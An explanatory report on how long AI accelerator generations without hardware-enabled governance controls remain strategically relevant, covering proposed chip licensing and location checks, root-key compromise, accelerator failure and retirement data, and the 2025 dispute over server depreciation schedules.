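# How long an ungoverned AI accelerator generation stays strategically relevant

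## What is an ungoverned accelerator generation, and what does it mean for one to stay relevant?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators, and Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use accelerators for training, the long computation that fits a model to its data, and for inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers.

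A generation is a family of accelerators that share one basic design. Nvidia has introduced a new one about every two years since 2020. The dates below are when Nvidia announced each generation; volume deliveries came months later.

| Generation | Main data-center chips | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | May 2017 |
| Ampere | A100 | May 2020 |
| Hopper | H100; H200 from November 2023 | March 2022 |
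| Blackwell | B200, GB200; later GB300 | March 2024 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | January 2026 |

Because AI depends heavily on these chips and few companies design them, researchers have proposed building controls into the chips, an approach usually called hardware-enabled governance. An ungoverned generation is one that lacks these controls, or one whose controls can no longer be trusted and cannot be repaired on chips already sold. These chips keep working, but how long they stay strategically relevant depends on how relevance is defined and when the period is taken to start.

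### What built-in controls would do

The most cited version of the idea is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its proposal centers on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would check that the chip's software is genuine and up to date and, where the rules call for it, that the chip holds a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The licence would expire unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed it, so a smuggled chip would run only until its licence lapsed.

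Usage reports rely instead on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot alter unnoticed. The chip can use it to issue a signed statement about its work, such as how much computation a training run used. An inspector can trust that statement without seeing the model or the data. CNAS had in mind rules requiring developers to report training runs above a set amount of computation.

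Location checks need the least new hardware. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that existing functions on advanced chips could support such checks with little delay, whereas other mechanisms may need years of research to become secure.

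In a 2024 working paper for the research institute RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues approached the matter through export law. Besides a licence that works without a network connection, they considered selling chips in fixed sets. The chips in a set communicate quickly with one another but not with chips outside it, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large training cluster. Later that year, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a general-purpose version, with international agreements in mind, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

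### How a generation ends up without them

CNAS acknowledged that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. The most important weakness here is at the lowest level of the design.

All these controls depend on the chip running the firmware, or low-level internal software, that its maker intended. At start-up the chip checks the firmware's digital signature against a root key, or a fingerprint of one, which the manufacturer has permanently burned into the silicon as a pattern of tiny fuses. This stops an attacker's software from replacing the key, but it also stops the maker from giving a new root key to chips in the field. The maker can fix an ordinary firmware bug by signing a corrected version, and a module like CNAS blocks the chip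 until the owner installs it. If the secret half of the root key leaks, this no longer works, because others can sign firmware that lacks the controls, the chip will accept it, and an owner who wants the controls gone has no reason to install the maker's fix. Makers can include spare keys and a way to retire old ones, but this helps only if the spares are still secret and the order to switch reaches the chip. A leak exposes only one chip if each has its own key, but the whole generation if all its chips rely on the same one.

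*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks that each check separately for authorization, because firmware-based off-switches have single points of failure that a sophisticated attacker could exploit. The design is for future chips and does nothing for those already installed.

Chips made before any governance mechanism existed are in the same position as chips whose mechanism has been broken. They still run, and nobody can add trustworthy controls remotely. The main difference is that a missing mechanism is known from the start, while a compromise may stay secret for years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the pool of chips without mechanisms grows with every month of delay, and places a high value on ways to retrofit some of them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export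 Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could enable licensing within a year on existing chips with certain fairly common security features. But the owner has to install the update, and the owners of most concern are the least likely to do so.

### Which controls exist in late 2026

Operating licences remain a proposal. When American policymakers suggested remote shut-offs for exported chips, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that hackers could also exploit a switch built for regulators. If Nvidia's statement is true, every generation it had sold by August 2025, from Volta to Blackwell, lacks a means of enforcing a licence and is ungoverned in that sense.

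Nvidia does have a tracking tool, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The tool is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American export auditors, and it covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a light program on the customer's servers, with no built-in locator or remote off switch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for failing to comply. An owner who stopped running the tool would arouse suspicion, but the chips would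 still work as before.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export and oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House's July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, would accept either timed checks against a trusted server or a certificate from an American-headquartered company that it keeps secure control of its chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final text of the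 annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so enactment looks likely, though it has not happened yet.

The act would govern much less than CNAS proposed. Eastland describes a duty to equip exported chips with location tracking or inventory monitoring, and inventory monitoring need not be built into the chip. The act would not require an operating licence or reports on what the chip computes. The bill as introduced, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks before any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. If the president signs at the end of December and the deadline is unchanged, the duty would begin around the middle of 2027. It would not cover chips that stay with their present owners or never leave the United States. PolicyRisk's *Chip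 Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, also describes a one-year study of tamper prevention and workload verification, after which the department could require further mechanisms within two years. On that schedule, stronger controls might not become compulsory until the end of 2029, and several more years of production would by then have added to the ungoverned stock.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

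Such stocks are usually compared in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates these in its public database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.

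H100e counts only a chip's peak speed on paper, so an H200 counts as one H100e even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at running big models. Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy and has since built an Inference Performance Index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that world capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while capacity for plain 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. H100e therefore overstates how well old chips keep up in agentic inference. A fixed stock that began the year with a tenth of the world total would end it with about 4% by H100e and about 2% by the index.

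Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and does not subtract those that owners have retired. Its Nvidia series begins in 2022, so it omits Volta and the early Ampere years, and most of its estimates have a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two. These limitations do not undermine comparisons between quantities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Three tests that can disagree

A generation is in frontier use if developers still use it to train models that are among the most capable of their time. World share is the generation's H100e divided by the world total. Absolute capacity is how much compute one actor can apply to a single job, compared with how much the job requires.

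A smuggling case shows how much these can differ. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 apiece, that is about 5,000 chips, or 5,000 H100e. Even if one buyer had put them all in one cluster, nobody would train a frontier model of late 2026 on it. The cluster would also be a negligible share of world compute, since Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter came to about 2 million H100e, 400 times as much.

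Yet the cluster still has considerable absolute capacity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so 5,000 of them perform 10^19. At a third of peak speed, they would reach the European threshold in about five weeks, or ten in 16-bit arithmetic. If the controls on those chips had failed, a regulator who cared about that threshold would have good reason to care about the chips for as long as enough of them kept running.

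Measures of relevance can also disagree in other ways. A generation in its first months on sale can be the best available for frontier training while accounting for very little of the installed base. A generation a few years older may make up a large share of world compute, but with ownership spread across thousands of companies that each have too little to do much alone.

The choice of test should therefore depend on the concern. A government worried about a rival overtaking its leading laboratories should look at frontier use. The parties to a treaty that limits total computing power need the share, because it measures how much of the world's computing power their monitoring misses. Absolute capacity is the right test for misuse by one determined group, or for any rule with a fixed computation threshold. Gomes expects the ungoverned portion of the world's hardware to shrink as newer chips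 with attestation (signed proof of what a chip is running) spread. That is sound as a claim about share, but it offers little reassurance about absolute capacity, since new chips elsewhere don't reduce what an existing cluster can do.

### Where the clock starts

Any answer in years also needs a starting date, which could be the generation's launch, its last sale, or the date its controls failed. Nvidia launched Hopper in March 2022, and Eastland reports that the company told investors only in late 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Counting Hopper's years from launch therefore gives a figure more than four years higher than counting from the youngest chips.

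Suppose a hypothetical generation launches with working controls in January 2028. The root key leaks in January 2030, the maker keeps selling chips with the old key for another year, and, for simplicity, every chip runs for six years. The last chip stops running in January 2037, which is nine years after launch, seven after the compromise and six after the last sale.

For frontier use, a generation's relevance is naturally measured from launch, because its standing depends on how soon better designs follow. For absolute capacity, the date of the last sale matters more, because the newest chips will last longest. A maker who learns of a compromise can therefore shorten the problem by immediately changing the key on new chips. The date of compromise determines how much is lost when controls fail. A leak in the first year removes the controls for nearly the whole period in which they would have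 been useful, while a leak in the eighth may matter very little. Of the three dates, this is the one outsiders are least likely to know, because whoever holds the key benefits from secrecy. Chips that never had controls have no date of compromise, so the sensible substitute is the day governments begin to rely on controls in newer chips, since from then on the older chips are the gap in those controls.

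## How long do data-center accelerators keep running?

An ungoverned chip is certain to stop mattering only when it stops running. Its service life is the time from installation until then. Arguments about service life often mix up three events: a chip can fail, a cloud company can stop renting out a working chip, or the maker can stop supporting the chip in new versions of its software. In the last case the chip still runs, but newer programs gradually stop supporting it. Of the three, only failure by itself reduces the world's computing power, and it is also the event with the least public data.

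### Retirement from the clouds

Cloud companies announce exact dates for retiring accelerators, so these dates are the easiest evidence to check. The table covers the K80 (launched in 2014), P100 (2016) and V100 (2017), three older Nvidia data-center GPUs.

| Chip | Cloud | End of service | Age at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google Cloud | 1 May 2024 | 7 years since Google first offered it |
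| V100 | Microsoft Azure | September 2025 | 8 years since Nvidia launched it |
| V100 | TWSC (Taiwan) | from the end of August 2026 | 9 years since Nvidia launched it |
| P100 | Google Cloud | 15 September 2026 | 9 years since Google first offered it |

Google's closing dates come from Google Cloud notices such as *NVIDIA P100 end of support*. Its opening dates come from AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017), which reported that the K80 had been in public beta since February 2017 and that the P100 joined it that September. The Taiwanese date comes from TWSC's *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*. The Azure date is second-hand, from Zeoli's newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), which also reports that the K80 left Azure at about seven years.

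Amazon's cloud, AWS, seems to have kept old chips longer than Google Cloud and Azure. *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, noted that ten-year-old server GPUs, the same age as the K80, had gone from the other two clouds but not from AWS.

Google's P100s worked to the end, since Google told customers that existing machines would run unaffected until the closing day. But nine years is the longest any one card can have been in Google's rental service, not the average. Google may have installed some of them well after 2017, and its notice doesn't include a count of cards that failed.

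Zeoli argues that none of these chips was withdrawn because it had stopped working, and Google's advice to P100 customers supports this. Google recommended moving to one of two newer GPUs, the T4 or the L4. It has since announced that it will close its T4 cloud service on 1 August 2027, so a customer who switched to the T4 on the P100's last day would have to move again within eleven months. Google appears to be simplifying its product list. Withdrawn chips are not necessarily scrapped, but when Trail of Bits asked what happens to ten-year-old server GPUs, it found nobody who could answer.

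Chips that companies keep for their own use do not appear in rental lists. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, relays a statement by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at 100% utilization. This is good evidence that an accelerator can do useful work at eight years old, but weaker evidence of how many do, because it leaves out any TPUs that Google had already removed. Google also has a financial interest in long equipment lifespans, which lower the yearly cost of equipment in its accounts.

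### The end of software support

Programs use Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to Zeoli, CUDA 13.0 dropped support for the Volta generation, which includes the V100, in August 2025, eight years after Volta launched. The V100 still runs everything built for earlier CUDA versions. But as AI software moves to newer CUDA releases, V100 owners will have to choose between staying on old versions and adapting new programs by hand.

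How much the loss of software support matters depends on the owner. A small company will probably buy or rent something newer. A government laboratory, or anyone with a few good engineers and a reason to keep the chips, can maintain its own software for years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), published a year after CUDA 13.0, describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that served a 70-billion-parameter language model to users for a year. Losing support makes an old generation more expensive to use, so fewer people will bother, but it does not set a date after which the hardware is unusable.

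Ending support for a generation could also leave its chips ungoverned. Under a licensing scheme like the one CNAS proposed, someone has to keep renewing licences and signing security fixes for as long as the chips run. If the maker stopped, every chip would shut down when its licence lapsed, and owners of working hardware would object. If the maker issued permanent licences instead, it would release the whole generation from control. Since owners ran the K80, P100 and V100 for seven to nine years or more, a licensing scheme needs a plan for at least that long.

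### Where "one to three years" comes from

If the claim that data-center GPUs wear out in one to three years is true, an ungoverned generation would be gone three years after its last sale, which would mostly settle how long it stays strategically relevant.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an estimate that cloud GPUs doing AI work are busy 60% to 70% of the time, and that a GPU at that load typically lasts one or two years, and three at most. The estimate comes from a person described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet, quoted in 2024 by Tech Fund, an investor who posts on X. Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's name, and the quotation included no fleet size or failure count.

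Sayers still repeated the claim in August 2026, adding that even lightly used data-center GPUs last five years at most. The same article includes Vahdat's statement about eight-year-old TPUs and suggests that TPUs last longer because they are specialised for AI, but it gives no failure data to support this. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs come from the same kind of factory and use the same kind of stacked memory, so a difference of several years in how fast they wear out would need an explanation.

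If the architect's claim was about breakage, the one public study that counted replacements in a large cluster of recent GPUs contradicts it. Staff replaced only four of that cluster's 448 A100s in almost two and a half years, but most should have failed in that time if GPUs typically survived one or two years. The architect may instead have meant how long a GPU stays the best hardware for a given slot, which is a separate question about money and power.

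### Why an interruption is not a replacement

A second alarming figure comes from a much better source, Meta's paper on its 2024 language model Llama 3, which Zeoli cites. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM3, the stacked high-bandwidth memory beside the processor.

Running 16,384 cards for 54 days amounts to about 2,424 card-years (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365), so the 220 GPU and memory events work out to about 9 a year for every 100 cards. People often quote this as a 9% annual failure rate, which suggests that Meta discards one card in eleven every year.

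Meta was counting stopped jobs, however. In a large training run, every GPU waits for results from the others, so a fault in one card can halt all 16,384. What happens to that card afterwards depends on the fault. The H100's memory stores extra check bits, which let the chip correct one flipped bit in a word as it runs, but not two. When two bits flip, the chip shuts down the affected program and, at its next reset, replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. It can do this for up to 512 rows. The training job fails, but the card returns to service. Operators remove a card when this repair fails repeatedly or when the card will not start.

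Estimates of how many failures need no repair vary a lot. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training quickly, reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs by restarting on the same hardware, while a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. A reset or a repair fixes some of the remaining failures, so not all of them require a replacement.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 cards, compared with 17 in the Llama 3 run. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU compute 7.4%, which together come to about 3 a year per 100 cards, compared with Llama 3's 9. Meta attributes the fall in compute faults to its earlier fixes and to quickly isolating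 GPUs that malfunction. The interruption rate depends so much on management that it is a poor measure of how fast the silicon wears. The fall also doesn't prove that Meta replaces fewer cards, since some of the isolated ones may be due for replacement.

### What operators have actually replaced

The best public replacement count comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers its error logs for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, some probably caused by bugs in users' programs. Staff replaced four A100s because they would not start up, and two H100s because of memory errors that the spare memory rows could not fix.

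The table gives these counts as yearly rates and adds the second-hand V100s from *DumpsterCluster*. The ranges are 95% intervals, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Cluster | GPUs | Period | GPUs lost | Loss per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.36% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Delta, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.82% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
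| *DumpsterCluster*, V100 | 128 | 1 year | 1 | 0.78% | 0.02% to 4.4% |

The ranges are wide because they are based on only six or seven dead cards. The A100 record is long enough to rule out a loss rate of several percent a year on that machine. The H100 record is too short to do the same, and one more bad month could have changed it noticeably.

The V100 cluster is small, but its chips were already old. It had 58 incidents in its year, and a restart or reboot fixed 50 of them. In the other eight, the cluster lost five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. *DumpsterCluster* divides all eight by the number of GPUs to get an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, which overstates the GPU losses eightfold. The cluster's builders had also sorted the second-hand cards for quality beforehand and left out the weakest. This would seriously bias an estimate for a new generation, but it matters less for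 judging how well the survivors of an old one hold up, because anyone collecting old chips would sort them too.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer gives a much larger sample, but its figures count memory errors and leave out cards that failed in other ways. Zeoli reports that Summit ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years and that only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, meaning two flipped bits in one word. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 0.4%, covers only about 2.4 years, from January 2020 to May 2022. It reports 295 double-bit errors on 112 GPUs. Oak Ridge took 11 of the 33 GPUs with more than one such error out of service.

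Summit's GPUs also did not work very hard. Oles and colleagues found that their lifetime average power use clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, on a chip that can draw 300. The 80% figure probably describes how much of the machine users had booked. The monthly number of double-bit errors stayed about level throughout, so there was no sign of the memory wearing out. But GPUs that had worked harder over their lives were somewhat more likely to have errors. Errors were most clearly linked to large swings in power use over the previous 15 minutes, and had little link to temperature. AI training puts heavier and more abrupt loads on a chip than most of Summit's work did, so Summit's record may overstate the reliability of GPUs used for training.

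### The evidence for faster failure

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, is the main case of GPUs failing in large numbers. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell et al., 2020) reports that Titan's 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework in just under seven years, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. The study covered more than 100,000 GPU-years and found that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away.

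Titan is a poor basis for a general rate of hardware loss, though *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as one. *GATE* takes the average Titan GPU to have lasted about 2.8 years before failing, and so assumes a loss of roughly 30% a year. If 2.8 years is the average age of the GPUs that failed, it leaves out those still working when Titan closed. Titan's rework also suggests trouble with particular parts, and *GATE* itself notes that the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues that Titan could have kept running and that Oak Ridge shut it down because newer hardware was a better use of its money and maintenance effort.

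Titan shows that a whole generation can share a weakness. A defect in the solder joints or circuit boards could disable a large part of an ungoverned generation within a few years, and owners who cannot get replacements from the maker would suffer most. But nobody could count on this in advance, so a government shouldn't plan on it.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM as having had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Compounded over a year, that is between about a fifth and nearly half of the equipment. IBM cannot have been losing GPUs permanently at that rate, and the figure covers hardware failures in general, which on the V100 cluster were mostly not GPU failures. But low permanent losses depend partly on repair. A company with a support contract can send a broken server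 back, while a holder of smuggled chips has to strip parts from other machines or find an independent repairer, and will lose some cards that a normal customer would have got back.

### How far the good record stretches

Delta is a university machine. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and about three-quarters of its jobs used a single GPU. A commercial cluster that trains large models around the clock is harder on its GPUs. Delta's H100s are also a special version packaged with a CPU, and Cui and colleagues think this tighter packaging is one reason they had fewer faults outside the memory than the A100s.

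Newer chips may have less reliable memory. The H100s on Delta had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per card as the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to capacity, since each H100 there has 96 GB of memory and each A100 has 40 GB, but both have a limit of 512 spare rows. Eight attempts to swap in a spare row failed on the H100s within 146 days, while none failed on the A100s in 895 days. Blackwell and Rubin chips have even more memory, so they could run out of spare rows sooner if Nvidia does not add more. However, the H100 problems came early in the machine's life, when faults often come from weak parts that operators then remove.

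Almost nothing is public about the long-term reliability of liquid-cooled racks, which hold much of the Blackwell generation. Summit also cooled its V100s with water, but a Blackwell GPU can draw 1,000 watts or more, over three times as much as a V100. Nvidia began delivering liquid-cooled Blackwell racks in volume only around the start of 2025, so no operating record can yet be much longer than two years.

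The companies that could settle this question keep their own records. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper from Meta, describes tracking the rate of hardware swaps separately from the rate of training failures. Outsiders don't have that swap rate by generation and age, and publishing it would do more to answer the question than any further study of a university cluster.

### What is left after six years

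If a generation loses a fixed share of its chips each year, the fraction left after n years is (1 − loss rate)^n.

| Annual loss | Left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 3% | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| 9% | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 4% |

Delta's A100 record supports the 1% row. The 3% row is about the highest rate consistent with its H100 record, and seems a reasonable guess for heavy commercial use. The 9% row shows what the Llama 3 figure would mean if Meta had lost a card in every GPU interruption, and the 30% row uses *GATE*'s interpretation of the Titan data. A constant rate is a simplification, because losses could rise once chips reach a certain age. The public record shows no such rise so far, but it contains very little data on heavily used chips more than five years old.

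Even the pessimistic loss rates would do little to limit what the cluster can train. On the earlier assumptions, the roughly 5,000 smuggled chips would reach the EU's threshold in about five weeks when new. After six years of losses at 3% a year, the remaining 4,200 would need six weeks. At 9%, the remaining 2,800 would need about nine weeks, which is still practical for a patient owner. Only a rate close to Titan's would be enough by itself to make the cluster impractical, leaving about 600 cards and a run of ten months.

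Owners will therefore retire most generations because they decide the old chips are no longer worth the power and rack space, not because the chips have broken.

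## What do depreciation schedules and the 2025 dispute over them show?

Owners mostly retire old chips when the chips no longer justify their power and rack space. Public companies publish something close to a forecast of when that will happen, because accounting rules require them to estimate how many years they will use their equipment. This estimate, called the accounting useful life, determines how fast the cost of servers reduces their reported profit. Most of the largest buyers of AI accelerators assume five or six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the true figure was two to three years. Nvidia disagreed, as did one of its biggest customers and several analysts. If either figure were a property of the chips themselves, governments would have a date after which they could stop worrying about an ungoverned generation.

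### How the cost of a server reaches the accounts

A company pays for servers when it buys them but records the cost as an expense gradually. Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, dividing the cost by the useful life and recording the same amount each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) applies this to $1 billion of GPU servers. The last column shows the servers' book value after three years, which is their cost minus the expense recorded so far.

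| Useful life | Expense per year | Value in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 million | $0 |
| 5 years | $200 million | $400 million |
| 6 years | $167 million | $500 million |

Every row has the same machines, the same spending and, by the end of the sixth year, the same total expense. A company with a three-year schedule records more expense at first and none in years four to six. A life that is too long therefore delays the expense, and profits look too high for as long as the company buys more servers each year than the year before.

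When a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, the change applies only from then on. A company two years into a four-year schedule on $1 billion of servers has $500 million left to record, or $250 million a year. If it then moves to a six-year schedule, it spreads that $500 million over four years instead of two, and the yearly expense falls to $125 million. Profit rises immediately although the servers have not changed, which is why investors are suspicious of these changes.

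### What the largest buyers assume

The table gives the current useful life of servers and each change since 2020, by the year it took effect. Sean collected the current figures, except Oracle's, from annual reports. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* gives Amazon's changes from 2022 on, with the wording of the filings. Oracle disclosed its two extensions in its fiscal 2023 and 2025 filings.

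| Company | Current life of servers | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for a subset | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), subset back to 5 (2025) |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | from 4–5 to 5.5 for most (2025) |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | 3 to 4 (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 6 (2022) |
| Oracle | 6 years | 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024) |
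| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 (2023) |

Amazon doubled the accounting life of its servers over four years. The 2022 extension reduced that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion, and the 2024 extension reduced that year's by $3.2 billion. Amazon attributed the 2022 change to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs. Microsoft gave a similar reason that year. *Microsoft Extends Life of Cloud Servers from Four to Six Years* quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that better software had made the equipment more efficient to operate and that it was lasting longer than the old schedules assumed.

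SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) points out that cloud providers moved to six-year depreciation before the surge in AI spending, then applied the same figure to AI servers. Six years was originally an estimate for ordinary servers. Among cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, SiliconANGLE lists four years for Nebius, five for Lambda and six for CoreWeave.

### The split of January 2025

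On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long their servers would last, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the estimated life of a subset of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological development, particularly in AI, in its annual report (Amazon, 2026). The change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion. Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

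Meta extended the life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years. It told investors that it had completed an assessment of useful lives but not what the assessment found. According to the annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs, the change reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and increased net income by $2.59 billion.

The two dollar figures are not directly comparable, because Amazon's includes equipment it bought during 2025, while Meta's covers only equipment already in service at the end of 2024. Amazon has not identified its subset, but the size can be estimated. Moving $1 billion of new servers from a six-year to a five-year schedule adds about $33 million a year in depreciation, so an extra $1.4 billion implies equipment that cost roughly $40 billion. The true cost would be lower if much of the equipment was already a few years old, and higher if Amazon installed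 much of it late in the year. Either way, the subset is probably too large to consist of only a few obsolete racks.

Critics took the difference between Amazon's and Meta's schedules as proof that companies pick whatever number suits them. Cooper disagrees, because both American and international rules define useful life as the time the reporting company expects to use the asset. Amazon rents servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, whereas Meta can move its older chips to its own systems, such as those that rank advertisements. An H100 could therefore reasonably have a five-year life at one company and a 5.5-year life at the other. For governance, who was right matters less than the fact that useful life depends on the owner's business and so is not a property of the chip.

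The one notable change in 2026 concerns buildings. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting with its 2027 fiscal year. Hood said the greater effect would be on reported capital spending, because the total will exclude more of Microsoft's future leases, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The chips inside are depreciated separately, and Microsoft's servers and network equipment still had useful lives of two to six years in fiscal 2026, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

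### Burry's argument

In a post on X on 10 November 2025, Burry, who became famous for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025) reports in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* that, by Burry's figures, the practice would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Burry called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era.

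His argument rests on how quickly better chips arrive. If owners replace their hardware every two to three years, he argued, it has real economic value for only that long, and a schedule of up to six years hides much of the cost. Jim Morrow, an investment manager who had been making the same argument for months, told Roytburg that companies lengthened their depreciation schedules just as Nvidia was shortening the time between generations. Richard Jarc, an analyst, estimated an even shorter economic life of one to two years. He said the strong demand for the three-year-old H100 was misleading because a few companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost.

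The size of Burry's estimate is plausible if one accepts the short life. For every $1 billion of servers depreciated over six years that last only three, annual expense is understated by $167 million. An understatement of $176 billion over three years averages about $59 billion a year, which would take roughly $350 billion of such servers. For comparison, Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Sounds Fresh Alarm On Big Tech’s AI Spending* reports that the largest companies were heading for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, though part of that goes on land, buildings and power.

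The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the two to three years, and the reasoning for that figure has a gap. A better chip gives buyers a reason to stop buying the old one, but owners have a reason to switch off the old one only if they need its power or space for something better, or if its work no longer pays for its electricity. Companies short of computing power tend to install the new generation alongside the old.

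Accountants also reject the word "fraud". National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that American rules treat a longer useful life as a change of estimate, which management may make when it has evidence that an auditor can check. Burry seems to have softened on this. In a September 2026 post about the same companies' lease and purchase commitments, he stressed that he was not alleging fraud, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*.

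### The replies

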